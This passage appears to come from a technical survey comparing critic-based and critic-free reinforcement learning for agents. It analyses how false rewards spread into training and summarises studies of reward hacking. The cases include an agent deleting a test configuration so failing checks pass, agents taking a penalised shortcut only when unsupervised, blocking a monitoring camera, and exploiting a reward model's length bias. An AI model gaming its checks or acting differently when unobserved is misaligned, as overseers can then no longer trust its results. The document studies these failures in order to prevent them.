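$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k \ge t} (r_k + e_k)\Bigr] = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k \ge t} e_k\Bigr]$$

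where both expectations start from action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. The critic thus learns the true value plus the expected sum of future errors. Suppose one action leads to a correct repair 30% of the time and to a false success another 20% of the time. Its value is 0.5, so the critic ranks it above an honest action that succeeds 40% of the time.

Only differences between actions matter for this ranking, so a grader that adds 0.1 to every attempt does no harm. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) mentions a less obvious harmless case, potential-based reward shaping. If the error at each step is $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for some function $\Phi$ that is zero at the end, the future errors add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is the same for every action in state $s_t$.

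The formula holds for one fixed policy. Q-learning looks for the policy with the largest sum of true value and expected error, so it will give up real successes if it can get more false ones. A policy gradient does the same more gradually. On average, REINFORCE follows the gradient of

$$\tilde J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t e_t\Bigr]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward that the operator intended. If some actions make favourable errors more likely, training reinforces those actions. Researchers call the result reward hacking: the agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

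### Errors that the critic adds

A baseline critic doesn't change this objective, even if it learned from a wrong reward, because the baseline still cancels on average.

Shan and colleagues go further and call value modelling "resistant to reward hacking". They contrast it with process reward models, which score each reasoning step and add those scores to the objective. A policy can collect high process scores without giving better answers, but it gains nothing on average by raising the critic's baseline. This argument is sound for a critic at $\lambda = 1$, the setting they used, but it covers only errors in the critic. A false final reward still reaches the policy in full. Their training runs rewarded correct maths answers, so they did not test the claim against a faulty reward.

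Below $\lambda = 1$, the argument no longer holds. Let $\varepsilon(s)$ be the critic's own error, the difference between its prediction and the training reward that the policy can really expect from state $s$. At $\lambda = 0$, the average credit for any step before the last is

$$\tilde A(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon(s_{t+1})\bigr] - \varepsilon(s_t)$$

where $\tilde A$ is the correct advantage for the training reward. The last term is the same for every action and cancels. The middle term depends on which state the action leads to, so the policy learns to move towards states that the critic overrates.

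Suppose a test program reports success whenever the agent has deleted the test configuration file. The critic learns to predict a high reward after this deletion. If its network treats similar histories alike, it may also assign a high value to a session in which the agent deleted a different configuration file, even though the test program still works correctly in that session. The update would then encourage a deletion that doesn't even earn the false reward. GRPO would not reinforce that deletion on average, because attempts that include it score 0. New attempts can correct the critic's mistake, but a fixed log may contain no examples that would.

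### A check that fails once in a hundred attempts

Suppose the agent can't yet repair the program at all, but deletes the test configuration in 1% of its attempts. The test program then finds no tests, reports no failures, and the attempt scores 1. The chance that a GRPO group of 16 contains at least one such attempt is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

The other 85% of groups produce no update. When a group contains one false success, each of its steps gets a credit of +0.94, and each step of the other 15 attempts gets −0.06. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which raises the +0.94 to +3.87.

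Small groups therefore hide the fault at first, but not for long. With eight groups per update, the chance that at least one contains a false success is already 72%, and each one makes the next more likely:

| Attempts with the deletion | Groups of 16 with at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 3% | 39% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 99.7% |

A critic trained on the same fresh attempts credits the last step first and the deletion later. At $\lambda = 0$, the first false success gives the last step a credit of about +1 and the deletion almost nothing, because the critic still predicts failure after a deletion. Once the critic has learned from a few of these attempts, the deletion gets about +1 and the other steps get almost nothing. GRPO reinforces the deletion along with every harmless command in the attempt, while an accurate critic reinforces mainly the deletion. The more accurate credit assignment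 that helps an agent learn a repair therefore also helps it learn to tamper.

A stored log can make the fault last longer, because a critic may train on the same false successes many times. If ten of 1,000 logged attempts are false successes, and every logged deletion of the file scored 1, the Q-value of deletion approaches 1. The start of the task has a value of only 0.01 if the critic averages over logged actions, but a value of 1 if it takes the maximum and some chain of logged actions leads from the start to a state where an attempt deleted the file.

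This is the hub example with a false reward at the end. An attempt that reached the hub and failed without tampering now provides the first half of a route to tampering. Taking the maximum over only familiar actions, as BCQ does, doesn't help, because the log contains the deletion. A replay buffer limited to successful attempts, like the one in SoLS, would contain only false successes for this task.

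If the operator saved the final state of each machine, then once someone finds the fault, they can correct the check, rescore all 1,000 logged attempts and retrain the critic from scratch without collecting new attempts. Otherwise, the wrong scores stay in the log. GRPO gets correct scores from the first batch after the correction, but its policy has already learned the deletion and needs new failed attempts to unlearn it.

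### Random grading mistakes

Critics look better when the mistakes are random. Suppose a grader reverses one verdict in five, whatever the agent did. An attempt with a true chance of success $p$ then has an expected score of

$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

All differences between actions shrink to 60% of their true size, but the actions keep the same order. So neither REINFORCE nor an averaging critic will favour the wrong action in the long run.

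The updates do become noisier. If all 16 attempts in a group failed, GRPO would make no update with an accurate grader. With this grader, 97% of such groups contain at least one false success, and the average is 3.2. In a group with three, every step of the three attempts wrongly marked as successes gets a credit of about +0.8. These credits cancel out only over many groups.

A critic can do that averaging before the policy update. If it has trained on 100 attempts that ended with similarly broken programs, their average score is about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.04. The average for correct repairs is about 0.8, so the critic can tell the two apart. At $\lambda = 0$, the steps before the last get their credit from these averages, and a reversed verdict directly affects only the last step. At $\lambda = 1$, the credit is $R - V(s_t)$, so a reversed verdict directly affects every step.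 The critic is then a baseline, which can reduce other noise but doesn't remove the grader's mistakes from the current attempt.

Taking a maximum over actions can also undo the averaging. If the log contains ten different actions at a state, each tried once and each a failure, there is an 89% chance that the grader marked at least one as a success. Q-learning would then give the state a value of 1, unless training on similar cases had lowered the network's estimate for that action.

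Averaging cannot remove the configuration fault, because every deletion earns the same false reward. More examples would only reinforce the critic's wrong estimate. A language model used as a grader may have both problems, reversing some verdicts at random and consistently scoring certain kinds of answers higher, such as longer ones.

### PPO and GRPO under the same noisy rewards

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, tested whether a better critic can compensate for a noisy reward. Their method is PPO with two changes to the critic. One forces it to compress its internal representation $z$ of the text $x$:

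$$-\log q(y \mid z) + \beta\, \text{KL}\bigl(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr)$$

The first term makes $z$ useful for predicting the return $y$. The second penalizes the amount of information $z$ keeps about the text, so the critic should drop details that don't help it predict $y$. The other change adds a language-modelling loss on tokens where the critic's word predictions are uncertain, which is meant to keep the critic sensitive to meaning.

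This design should help more with random noise than with a consistent error. If the reward model scores long replies higher, length helps predict the reward, and the penalty does not specifically discourage the critic from using it.

The main experiment nevertheless involved such a fault. An 8-billion-parameter model acted as a telephone assistant that takes calls for its user, and a reward model trained on 36,000 labelled samples scored it. GPT-4o then talked to the trained assistant and graded it with a fixed rubric. The scores are averages of three completion measures:

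| Training steps | GRPO | PPO | PPO with the changes applied to the reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 39.1% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| End | 36.2% | 40.1% | 47.7% | 83.8% |

With PPO and GRPO, replies grew sharply longer as quality fell. Zhu and colleagues think the policies were exploiting the reward model's preference for length. VRPO's replies stayed about the same length. PPO's ordinary critic only delayed the collapse, while VRPO's modified critic prevented most of it. Similar changes to the reward model helped much less, so the critic seems to have been the better place to make them.

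VRPO's practical advantage over PPO is smaller than it appears in the last row. An operator who checked quality at step 50 and stopped training there would have got the same result from either method. VRPO's quality also declined, ending about two points below the starting model.

It is also unclear why VRPO worked. If the critic was only a baseline, it could not have changed which replies the reward favoured on average, but Zhu and colleagues don't state their lambda, so we can't tell whether it was. The policy may have learned less from the preference for length because the critic filtered it out when assigning credit, or because later updates were weaker for some other reason. They separately measured the overlap between the 20 tokens with the highest advantages in each answer and keywords chosen by GPT-4o. It was 26.8% for VRPO and 24.0% for PPO, too small a difference to explain much.

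They also trained models on maths and science questions without trusted answers. The model answered each question five times, and its most common answer became the label if enough of the five agreed. Some labels were therefore wrong, and wrong in ways the model already tended towards. These are average accuracies on seven benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
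| Before training | 22.4% | 30.8% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 14.4% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| GRPO without the two divisions | 23.7% | 32.2% | 36.6% |
| Reinforce++ (no critic) | 18.6% | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| PPO | 20.6% | 32.5% | 34.6% |
| VRPO | 25.1% | 34.6% | 38.1% |

In the first column, GRPO did much worse than PPO, but GRPO without its divisions by length and standard deviation beat PPO by three points. Neither version of GRPO has a critic, so the divisions may have caused the low score. With the largest model, all three critic-free methods did better than ordinary PPO. Llama 3.1, trained on maths labels that were only 42% accurate, ended below its starting accuracy with every method, and PPO again did worse than GRPO (22.8% against 23.9%).

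VRPO had the best average for every model, but some of its leads are fragile. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat the corrected GRPO by 1.4 points, all from one 30-problem benchmark where VRPO scored the equivalent of three more correct answers. Zhu and colleagues repeated VRPO with four random seeds on maths and found differences below half a point, but they don't report such repeats for PPO or GRPO.

One comparison supports the idea that the critic is a good place to handle noise. Adding the language-modelling loss to the policy instead of the critic gave an average maths accuracy of 37.9%, compared with 42.4% for the full method. These runs trained on the benchmark questions, with labels chosen by vote from 32 answers.

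### Agents learn the wrong reward without a critic too

The telephone assistant had no files or tests to tamper with. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters as agents in small text gridworlds where such shortcuts exist. The agents learned from an observed reward, while the researchers kept a hidden score for the behaviour they wanted.

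In one world, the shortest path to the goal crosses a particular tile. The observed reward penalizes crossing it only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always does. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40, close to the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures, so the gap came from training on the wrong reward.

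The deletion occurs once in a hundred attempts, but the models found this shortcut almost immediately, so rarity did not protect against it. Prompting the agent to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried GiGPO to see whether finer credit assignment would help. It led to the same behaviour as GRPO in the two worlds where they report the comparison. They conclude that the agent never tried the safe path, so there was nothing for finer credit to reward. In the supervisor world, another reason to expect no help is that the shortcut earns more observed reward, so more accurate credit for that reward would still favour it.

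In a second world, a boat race, the larger models did badly on the wrong reward as well as on the hidden score. The agent is supposed to complete laps and gets a reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The larger models instead stepped on and off a single arrow tile, for an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The researchers estimate that completing laps could have earned about 50 in observed reward. A critic that combined parts of different laps might have raised both scores, but these experiments included no learned critic, and the reported GiGPO comparison leaves out the boat race.

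A direct test would add a known fault to an end-of-task check and train the same agent with GRPO, with PPO at $\lambda = 1$, and with a bootstrapped critic. Neither study did this. The VRPO experiments come closest because they used the same noisy reward for PPO and GRPO, but they don't compare a baseline critic with a bootstrapped one.

### When pessimism outweighs the reward

In some offline experiments, critics learned good behaviour from rewards that were completely wrong. Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in fixed logs with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, none of which were language models.

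They explain the results with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. The logged attempts are poor, but they follow a useful pattern. Attempts that touched the lava ended at once, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic critic gives low values to whatever would have followed an attempt that ended early. The key is therefore the safest place, because the log covers what happens after the agent reaches it. All three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy, whereas imitating the log failed.

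In general, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ never leaves the states and actions in the log}$$

where $\tilde J$ is again the expected training reward. If every policy that meets the condition is good, the reward hardly matters. They call this tendency to stay within the log a survival instinct.

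Their clearest examples are simulated robots that have to move forward without falling. The table gives the average number of steps before a fall, up to a maximum of 1,000, for two logs of mediocre attempts. ATAC is a strongly pessimistic critic-based method, and the other two are the implicit and conservative Q-learning described earlier. For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the falls from the logs, so the second row is the fair comparison:

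| Reward in the log | Hopper: ATAC | Hopper: implicit | Hopper: conservative | Walker: ATAC | Walker: implicit | Walker: conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 808 | 571 | 851 | 977 | 930 | 991 |
| True, falls removed | 840 | 446 | 504 | 990 | 517 | 130 |
| Zero | 1,000 | 539 | 595 | 1,000 | 831 | 105 |
| Random | 999 | 595 | 447 | 998 | 977 | 87 |
| Negated | 998 | 631 | 962 | 1,000 | 739 | 322 |

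The robots in the logs stayed up for 457 and 840 steps on average. ATAC kept them up longer with every reward. Conservative Q-learning did badly on the walker, but it did about as badly with the true reward once the falls were missing, so the wrong rewards can't be the main cause.

The effect depends on the log. A third robot can't fall, so all its attempts have the same length, and staying within the log is little indication of quality. With wrong rewards, this robot's agents mostly did no better than imitation. Logs from many different policies also caused problems, because they allow many ways of surviving, some of them bad. So more varied data, which is usually an advantage, can make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward.

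Li and colleagues also used the true score to choose the strength of pessimism separately for each log and each reward. They tried at most four combinations of settings per method, then trained ten new runs with the best one. An operator with only the wrong reward could not choose settings this way.

Decision Transformer, which has no critic, was also mostly insensitive to the reward in these tests, so the tolerance is not specific to critics. The tolerant methods all stay close to the logged behaviour, and a method that partly ignores a wrong reward may also partly ignore a correct one. Li and colleagues warn that if a log is biased towards bad behaviour, even the right reward may not correct it.

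With the faulty test program, pessimism makes the agent less likely to discover the fault if the log contains no deletions. If the log does contain one, the method will choose it because it is a familiar action with a high reward. An operator who can recognize the tampering could remove those steps from the log before training. Li and colleagues did something similar on a robot safety benchmark by dropping every step that violated a safety limit. Ordinary offline methods then performed about as well as specialized ones on most tasks, but they still broke the limits on tasks that required moving in a circle.

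### Keeping later rewards from reaching earlier steps

Another remedy is to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent on each action using only that action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of it. The overseer can consider later consequences when judging the action.

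In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward if it passes those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the model for writing tests that are too easy, because the program is then more likely to pass. MONA removes that incentive by not using the reward for passing to train the test-writing step. The language-model tasks had only two steps, but MONA also avoided multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training produced in a longer gridworld task, where the agent could block a camera that monitored it.

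In the error formula, MONA removes every later $e_k$ from the credit for step $t$. If an agent deleted the test configuration halfway through a task, that step would get no credit from the later false success, and an overseer who saw no reason for the deletion would not approve it. But the step of finding the faulty function would get no credit from a real success either. Its credit would depend entirely on the overseer recognizing its importance, which a critic is supposed to learn to judge from outcomes.

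Setting lambda to 0 does not have this effect, because the critic's prediction $V(s_{t+1})$ still includes the final reward it expects, even when that reward is for a false success. GRPO passes the same reward back by copying it to every step. MONA's results are therefore evidence for limiting how far back an unreliable reward is passed, but they don't favour either a critic or GRPO for passing it back.

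## Do the critic and the policy learn the same goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. If two goals earned the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't show which one the agent learned. The difference appears only in a new situation where the two goals diverge. A critic and a policy trained on the same attempts may turn out to depend on different cues there.

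### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

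This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one in training. If the agent had got stuck or run into an enemy, it would have failed through a loss of ability instead. Goal misgeneralization also differs from exploiting a wrong reward, which can earn an agent a good score. Here the reward was right, and the agent scored badly on it in the test.

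The agents had trained on 100,000 different levels, but this variety didn't help because the coin was in the same place in all of them. Placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few training levels that distinguish the two goals may still not be enough to teach a policy the right one. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal then earns, on average, at most 0.01 less than the best policy. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore produce that policy.

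REINFORCE, PPO and Q-learning are all methods for maximizing expected reward, so this argument applies to all three and gives no reason to prefer one. It shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Which goal the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where its reward falls furthest below the best achievable. An agent that ignores the coin would then keep getting levels with the coin elsewhere. They prove that an idealized version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization. In their gridworld experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced the problem but did not always eliminate it.

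### What the critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, so each agent had a critic as well as a policy, and the two shared image-processing layers. Lambda was 0.95, so the observed outcome had a weight of only about 17% in the credit for an action 35 steps before the coin. The critic's predictions supplied most of the rest.

To find out what the critic's predictions depended on, the researchers averaged its predicted values over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic, too, had therefore learned a cue that merely coincided with the reward.

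Langosco and colleagues then used attribution maps to look for the part of the image that raised the value. These maps show how strongly the critic's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too. The researchers treat the maps with caution because the direction of an effect was often hard to interpret. A buzzsaw sometimes seemed to increase the value, for example, although touching one is harmful. They conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin may still have had some effect.

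"Move right" and "move to the wall" lead to the same behaviour as long as the wall is solid, so the researchers made it permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked just before the wall, at around step 35. A policy that followed the critic's values would have stayed at the wall or returned to it.

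Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases. The policy had learned to move right, the critic gave its highest values near the wall, and neither had learned to rely on the coin. They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values.

The mismatch is clear, but it might have a simpler explanation. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had never been beyond the wall. PPO reinforced actions that did better than expected, which in these levels were usually moves to the right. The critic was trained to predict the reward still to come, which was most certain just before the coin. The policy and the critic had both learned something correct about the training levels, and nothing in training required them to agree beyond the wall. The different inductive biases may come mostly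 from different training targets.

The experiment also had no critic-free agent for comparison, so it can't show whether the critic contributed to the policy's mistake. The policy responded somewhat to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

### Predicting a reward takes more information than choosing an action

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why critics and policies might rely on different features. In the game Ninja, the goal is always to the right and gives a reward of 10. Two levels can start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, so moving right is the best first action in both. But a trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, the starting positions would be worth about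 7.9 and 6.1.

The critic has to give these two positions different values, although they don't differ in any way that matters for the next move. It can do so by memorizing the background, which is black in one level and blue in the other. That works on the training levels, but the background of a new level can't be used to predict its length.

The same problem can arise without a discount. Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts on one repository and 20% on another. Reading the failing test may be the right first step in both, so the policy doesn't need to distinguish them at the start. The critic does, because it has to predict a different success rate for each, and it may rely on a detail such as the project's name. If the critic and the policy share a network, training the critic could make the policy depend on such details too.

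Using two networks isn't enough to solve the problem in these games. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments in which separate networks learned much worse even on the training levels, because the policy's own updates are too noisy for its network to learn useful visual features from them. Their method, DAAC, therefore also trains the policy network to predict advantages. An advantage compares actions within one state, so it depends less on the length of the level.

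The agents trained on 200 levels of each of 16 games and were then tested on new levels. With PPO's score set to 100, DAAC scored 162.3 on the new levels. Phasic policy gradient, an earlier method that, unlike DAAC, also trains the policy network to predict values, scored 152.2. On the training levels, phasic policy gradient scored higher, at 144.5 to DAAC's 131.0. Training the policy network to predict values therefore seems to have helped more on familiar levels than on new ones.

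Results from two further variants support the same conclusion. One kept the networks separate but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network to predict both values and advantages. Both variants did worse than DAAC on the four games tested.

Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence because the number of training levels could have caused both effects. They say they have no firm theory of why predicting advantages helps. They expect it to help most in tasks that vary in length and require the agent to reach a goal while seeing only part of the environment. Many language-agent tasks have these features.

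DAAC's critic still appeared to memorize the length of its training levels, but this no longer harmed the policy. The critic learned from observed returns, so bootstrapping can't explain the memorization. Memorized differences between tasks may not distort the credit for most steps. For example, if a critic overestimates the value of every state in one repository by 0.2, the error cancels in $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ for every step before the last.

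Garcin and McInroe (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar division when they separated the policy and critic networks. The policy's network specialized in information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's specialized in values and in how the environment changes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a shared network may learn features that suit value prediction but not the policy, or the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training.

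### Why bootstrapping may encourage memorization

A critic's training target can also affect how well it generalizes. Suppose all of a critic's predictions are 0.2 too low, and the discount is 0.99. The TD target for each state uses the prediction for the next state, so it is 0.198 too low. The difference between prediction and target is only 0.002, so the critic hardly changes. If the predictions instead alternated between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high from one state to the next, the difference would be 0.398, and TD would correct the error about 200 times as fast.

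Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general result for a critic that stores its values in a table. They split the critic's error into patterns over the states. If $\mu_i$ is the factor by which pattern $i$ carries over, on average, from one state to the next, its size $e_i$ after training time $t$ is

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, e^{-(1-\gamma\mu_i)\,t}$$

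where $\gamma$ is the discount. A constant error has $\mu_i = 1$ and an alternating one has $\mu_i = -1$. With Monte Carlo targets, every pattern shrinks at the same rate, $e^{-t}$. TD therefore learns sharp differences between neighbouring states first and the overall shape of the values last. The overall shape is the part most likely to carry over to new states. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained this way from the start learns to treat states separately, much as a table does.

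Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one state and measured how much its output changed on others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the outputs of networks trained by Q-learning changed less on other states than those of untrained networks. In the games Raileanu and Fergus used, the outputs of DAAC's critic also changed less than those of the policies early in training. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to temporal-difference learning, but Raileanu and Fergus describe that critic's target as the observed return. The difference may therefore come from predicting values, whether or not the critic learns by temporal differences.

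Lyle and colleagues trained a new network to imitate a finished PPO agent, without any value prediction, and in several games the copy did better than the original on new levels. But the copy also learned from a fixed target, while the original's targets kept changing during training, and that difference alone might explain the improvement.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared Q-learning with REINFORCE. Their agents saw a small window of an image and could move it or guess what the image showed. The researchers measured how strongly learning from one example $u$ affects another example $v$ by comparing the gradients of the network's output $f$:

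$$\rho_{u,v} = \nabla_\theta f(u) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(v)$$

This quantity is called interference, although some of it is necessary for generalization. With enough training data, Q-learning agents with less interference tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance. REINFORCE agents mostly showed no strong relationship between the two.

Evidence linking interference to generalization is limited. Across all Q-learning runs, the correlation was too weak to show a clear trend, and the number of training examples accounted for most of the gap. Ordinary regression, which predicts numbers without bootstrapping, also behaved somewhat like Q-learning.

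A separate test gives more direct evidence about bootstrapping. Bengio and colleagues trained critics to evaluate an expert's play in Atari games, using different values of lambda. As lambda approached 1, the gradients for neighbouring states became more alike, so learning about one state carried over more to the next.

When attempts rarely reach the same state, a critic can only stitch them together by generalizing across similar states, so TD would weaken stitching if it makes the critic treat those states separately. This need not happen in every task. In the box-moving experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, Q-learning handled new combinations of familiar boards and goals very well. The effect may also be smaller for language agents with a single reward at the end, because Lyle and colleagues found it mainly in games with frequent rewards. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem in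 their terminal agents' critic by training it on observed outcomes.

### Removing the critic from a robot's training

In a July 2026 experiment with robots, Fei, Yu and colleagues (*WCM*) tested whether removing the critic improves behaviour in new situations. They used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They mainly propose a critic that takes several past images as input and also learns to predict what comes next, but in this test they fixed the critic's value at 0 for every observation.

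The original method was Flow-SDE, a version of PPO for models that generate movements from random noise. Its performance in new situations rose early in training and fell later. With the critic's value fixed at 0, the agent did better in new situations than a Flow-SDE agent that performed comparably in familiar ones. Fei and colleagues conclude only that the overfitting "may be linked to the critic model".

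That caution seems right, because fixing the value at 0 changes more than one thing. If the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end and there is no discount, the credit for step $t$ of a $T$-step attempt becomes

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{\,T-t} R$$

This removes the baseline as well as bootstrapping. Failures no longer produce an update, unless the training code rescales the credits, and early steps in a successful attempt get less credit than later ones. Any of these changes could have affected how the agent generalized. The comparison matches agents by their performance on familiar tasks, so it doesn't show that training without a critic gives the best final agent.

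The main experiments in *WCM* include evidence in favour of critics. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks where a robot picks up and places objects. The new situations changed what the robot saw, what it had to handle or how it had to carry out the task. The paper that introduced π-StepNFT, one of the rival methods, had argued that PPO's critic overfits.

| Robot model | Training method | Familiar situations | New situations |
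|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Flow-SDE | 78.8% | 39.3% |
| π0 | π-StepNFT | 79.2% | 50.4% |
| π0 | Flow-SDE with the new critic | 84.4% | 51.5% |
| π0.5 | Flow-SDE | 90.9% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | π-StepNFT | 85.4% | 59.5% |
| π0.5 | Flow-SDE with the new critic | 91.9% | 64.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | GRPO | 94.1% | 60.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO | 97.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO with the new critic | 99.0% | 77.9% |

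On OpenVLA-OFT, PPO with an ordinary critic beat critic-free GRPO by 3.6 points in familiar situations and by 16.5 points in new ones. On the other two models, changing the critic improved results in new situations by 12 to 15 points. So a critic can help or harm generalization, depending on how it learns and which model it helps train.

The prediction task seems to be an important part of the new critic. When Fei and colleagues varied its weight in the training loss, success in new situations changed by up to 10.6 points, compared with 2.7 in familiar ones. Giving the critic more past images without the prediction task didn't help much.

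Fei and colleagues also describe a policy that seems to have picked up a misleading cue from its critic. They used a critic that saw only one image at a time to train real robots to fold cloth, and the robots tended to push their grippers into the table until the motors stalled. A gripper has to come down to table height to grasp the cloth, so that position often preceded success. From one image, the critic couldn't tell whether contact with the table was useful or harmful. The new critic's values dropped when the gripper hit the table, and robots trained with it rarely hit the table.

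### What changes when the critic stays in use

PPO users normally discard the critic after training. Only the policy then chooses actions, so the critic's errors in situations that first arise after training do no harm. The critic may still have influenced the policy during training, through bootstrapped credit or a shared network. A shared network is less of a concern when the critic is a separate language model, as it often is in PPO. But training SAC-GLAM's critic also updated the policy's weights, and NLAC used one model for both roles.

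Some methods keep using the critic after training. ILQL, for example, uses it to adjust token probabilities. Suppose a support agent was trained on cases in which it could close a ticket only after the customer's problem was solved. The agent was correctly rewarded for solving problems, but closing the ticket always coincided with solving the problem. The operator then moves the agent to a system that also lets it close unsolved tickets. In an unsolved case, the policy might assign a probability of 5% to closing the ticket and 95% to asking another question, while the critic scores closing at 0.9 and asking at 0.6.

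If the agent follows the policy alone, it closes the ticket 5% of the time. ILQL's formula raises this to 37% with $\eta = 8$ and 86% with $\eta = 16$. If the agent instead samples several actions and takes the one the critic scores highest, it closes the ticket whenever closing it is among the samples, which happens 40% of the time with 10 samples and 92% with 50. More search therefore gives the critic's mistaken goal more influence over what the agent does.

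The policy can also misgeneralize when the critic doesn't, in which case ranking actions by the critic's scores would improve behaviour. CoinRun isn't an example of this, because the policy and the critic both ignored the coin. An agent guided by that critic might have stopped at the permeable wall, but it would still have missed a coin elsewhere.

Keeping the critic also lets the operator compare it with the policy. In CoinRun, the critic's value estimate fell after the agent passed through the wall, which could have alerted an operator to an unfamiliar situation. This comparison would miss any mistake that the two share, such as ignoring the coin.

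Using one model for both roles makes such a check less independent. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a robot model that generates several possible movements, each with a predicted chance of success, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. Such a model risks what the paper calls "value hallucination" if it learns actions and predictions from the same weighting of the data. It should learn actions mainly from good attempts but has to learn predictions from failures as well.

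Some of the critics that worked best in training can't easily be used to rank actions once the agent is in use. Wei and colleagues' critic for terminal agents, for example, received hidden tests, which operators usually don't have for real tasks. A critic for real tasks would have to learn without them, and its predictions could depend more on misleading cues.

### From games and robots to language agents

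CoinRun is the only experiment here that clearly separates an agent's goal from its ability. The other game results and the robot results show how well agents perform in new situations, but a robot that fails to grasp an unfamiliar object may still have been trying to do the right task. These experiments support the idea that critics and policies generalize differently, but provide less evidence about whether the two learn different goals.

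CoinRun agents also started without any knowledge of games, and nobody told them to collect a coin. A language agent starts with extensive knowledge and usually has a written description of its task, either of which might steer it towards the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention language descriptions of tasks as one approach researchers are investigating. But even when an agent has instructions, other features of its attempts can coincide with success. If a coding agent's successful attempts all end with a confident summary, for example, a critic could learn to predict success from the summary even though the task description never mentions one.

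Shan and colleagues tested how language-model critics handle unfamiliar problems, though they used reasoning questions instead of agent tasks. They trained an ordinary critic and their reasoning critic on the same set of maths problems, then tested both on easier maths, harder maths and general science. The reasoning critic was only modestly more accurate on familiar problems, but its squared error on the harder maths was less than half the ordinary critic's.

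An ordinary critic's accuracy on familiar tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how it will rank actions on new ones. Shan and colleagues also think that the ordinary critic became less reliable during training as the policy moved away from its starting point. They compared two critics, so their results don't show whether a policy would have handled the same change better.
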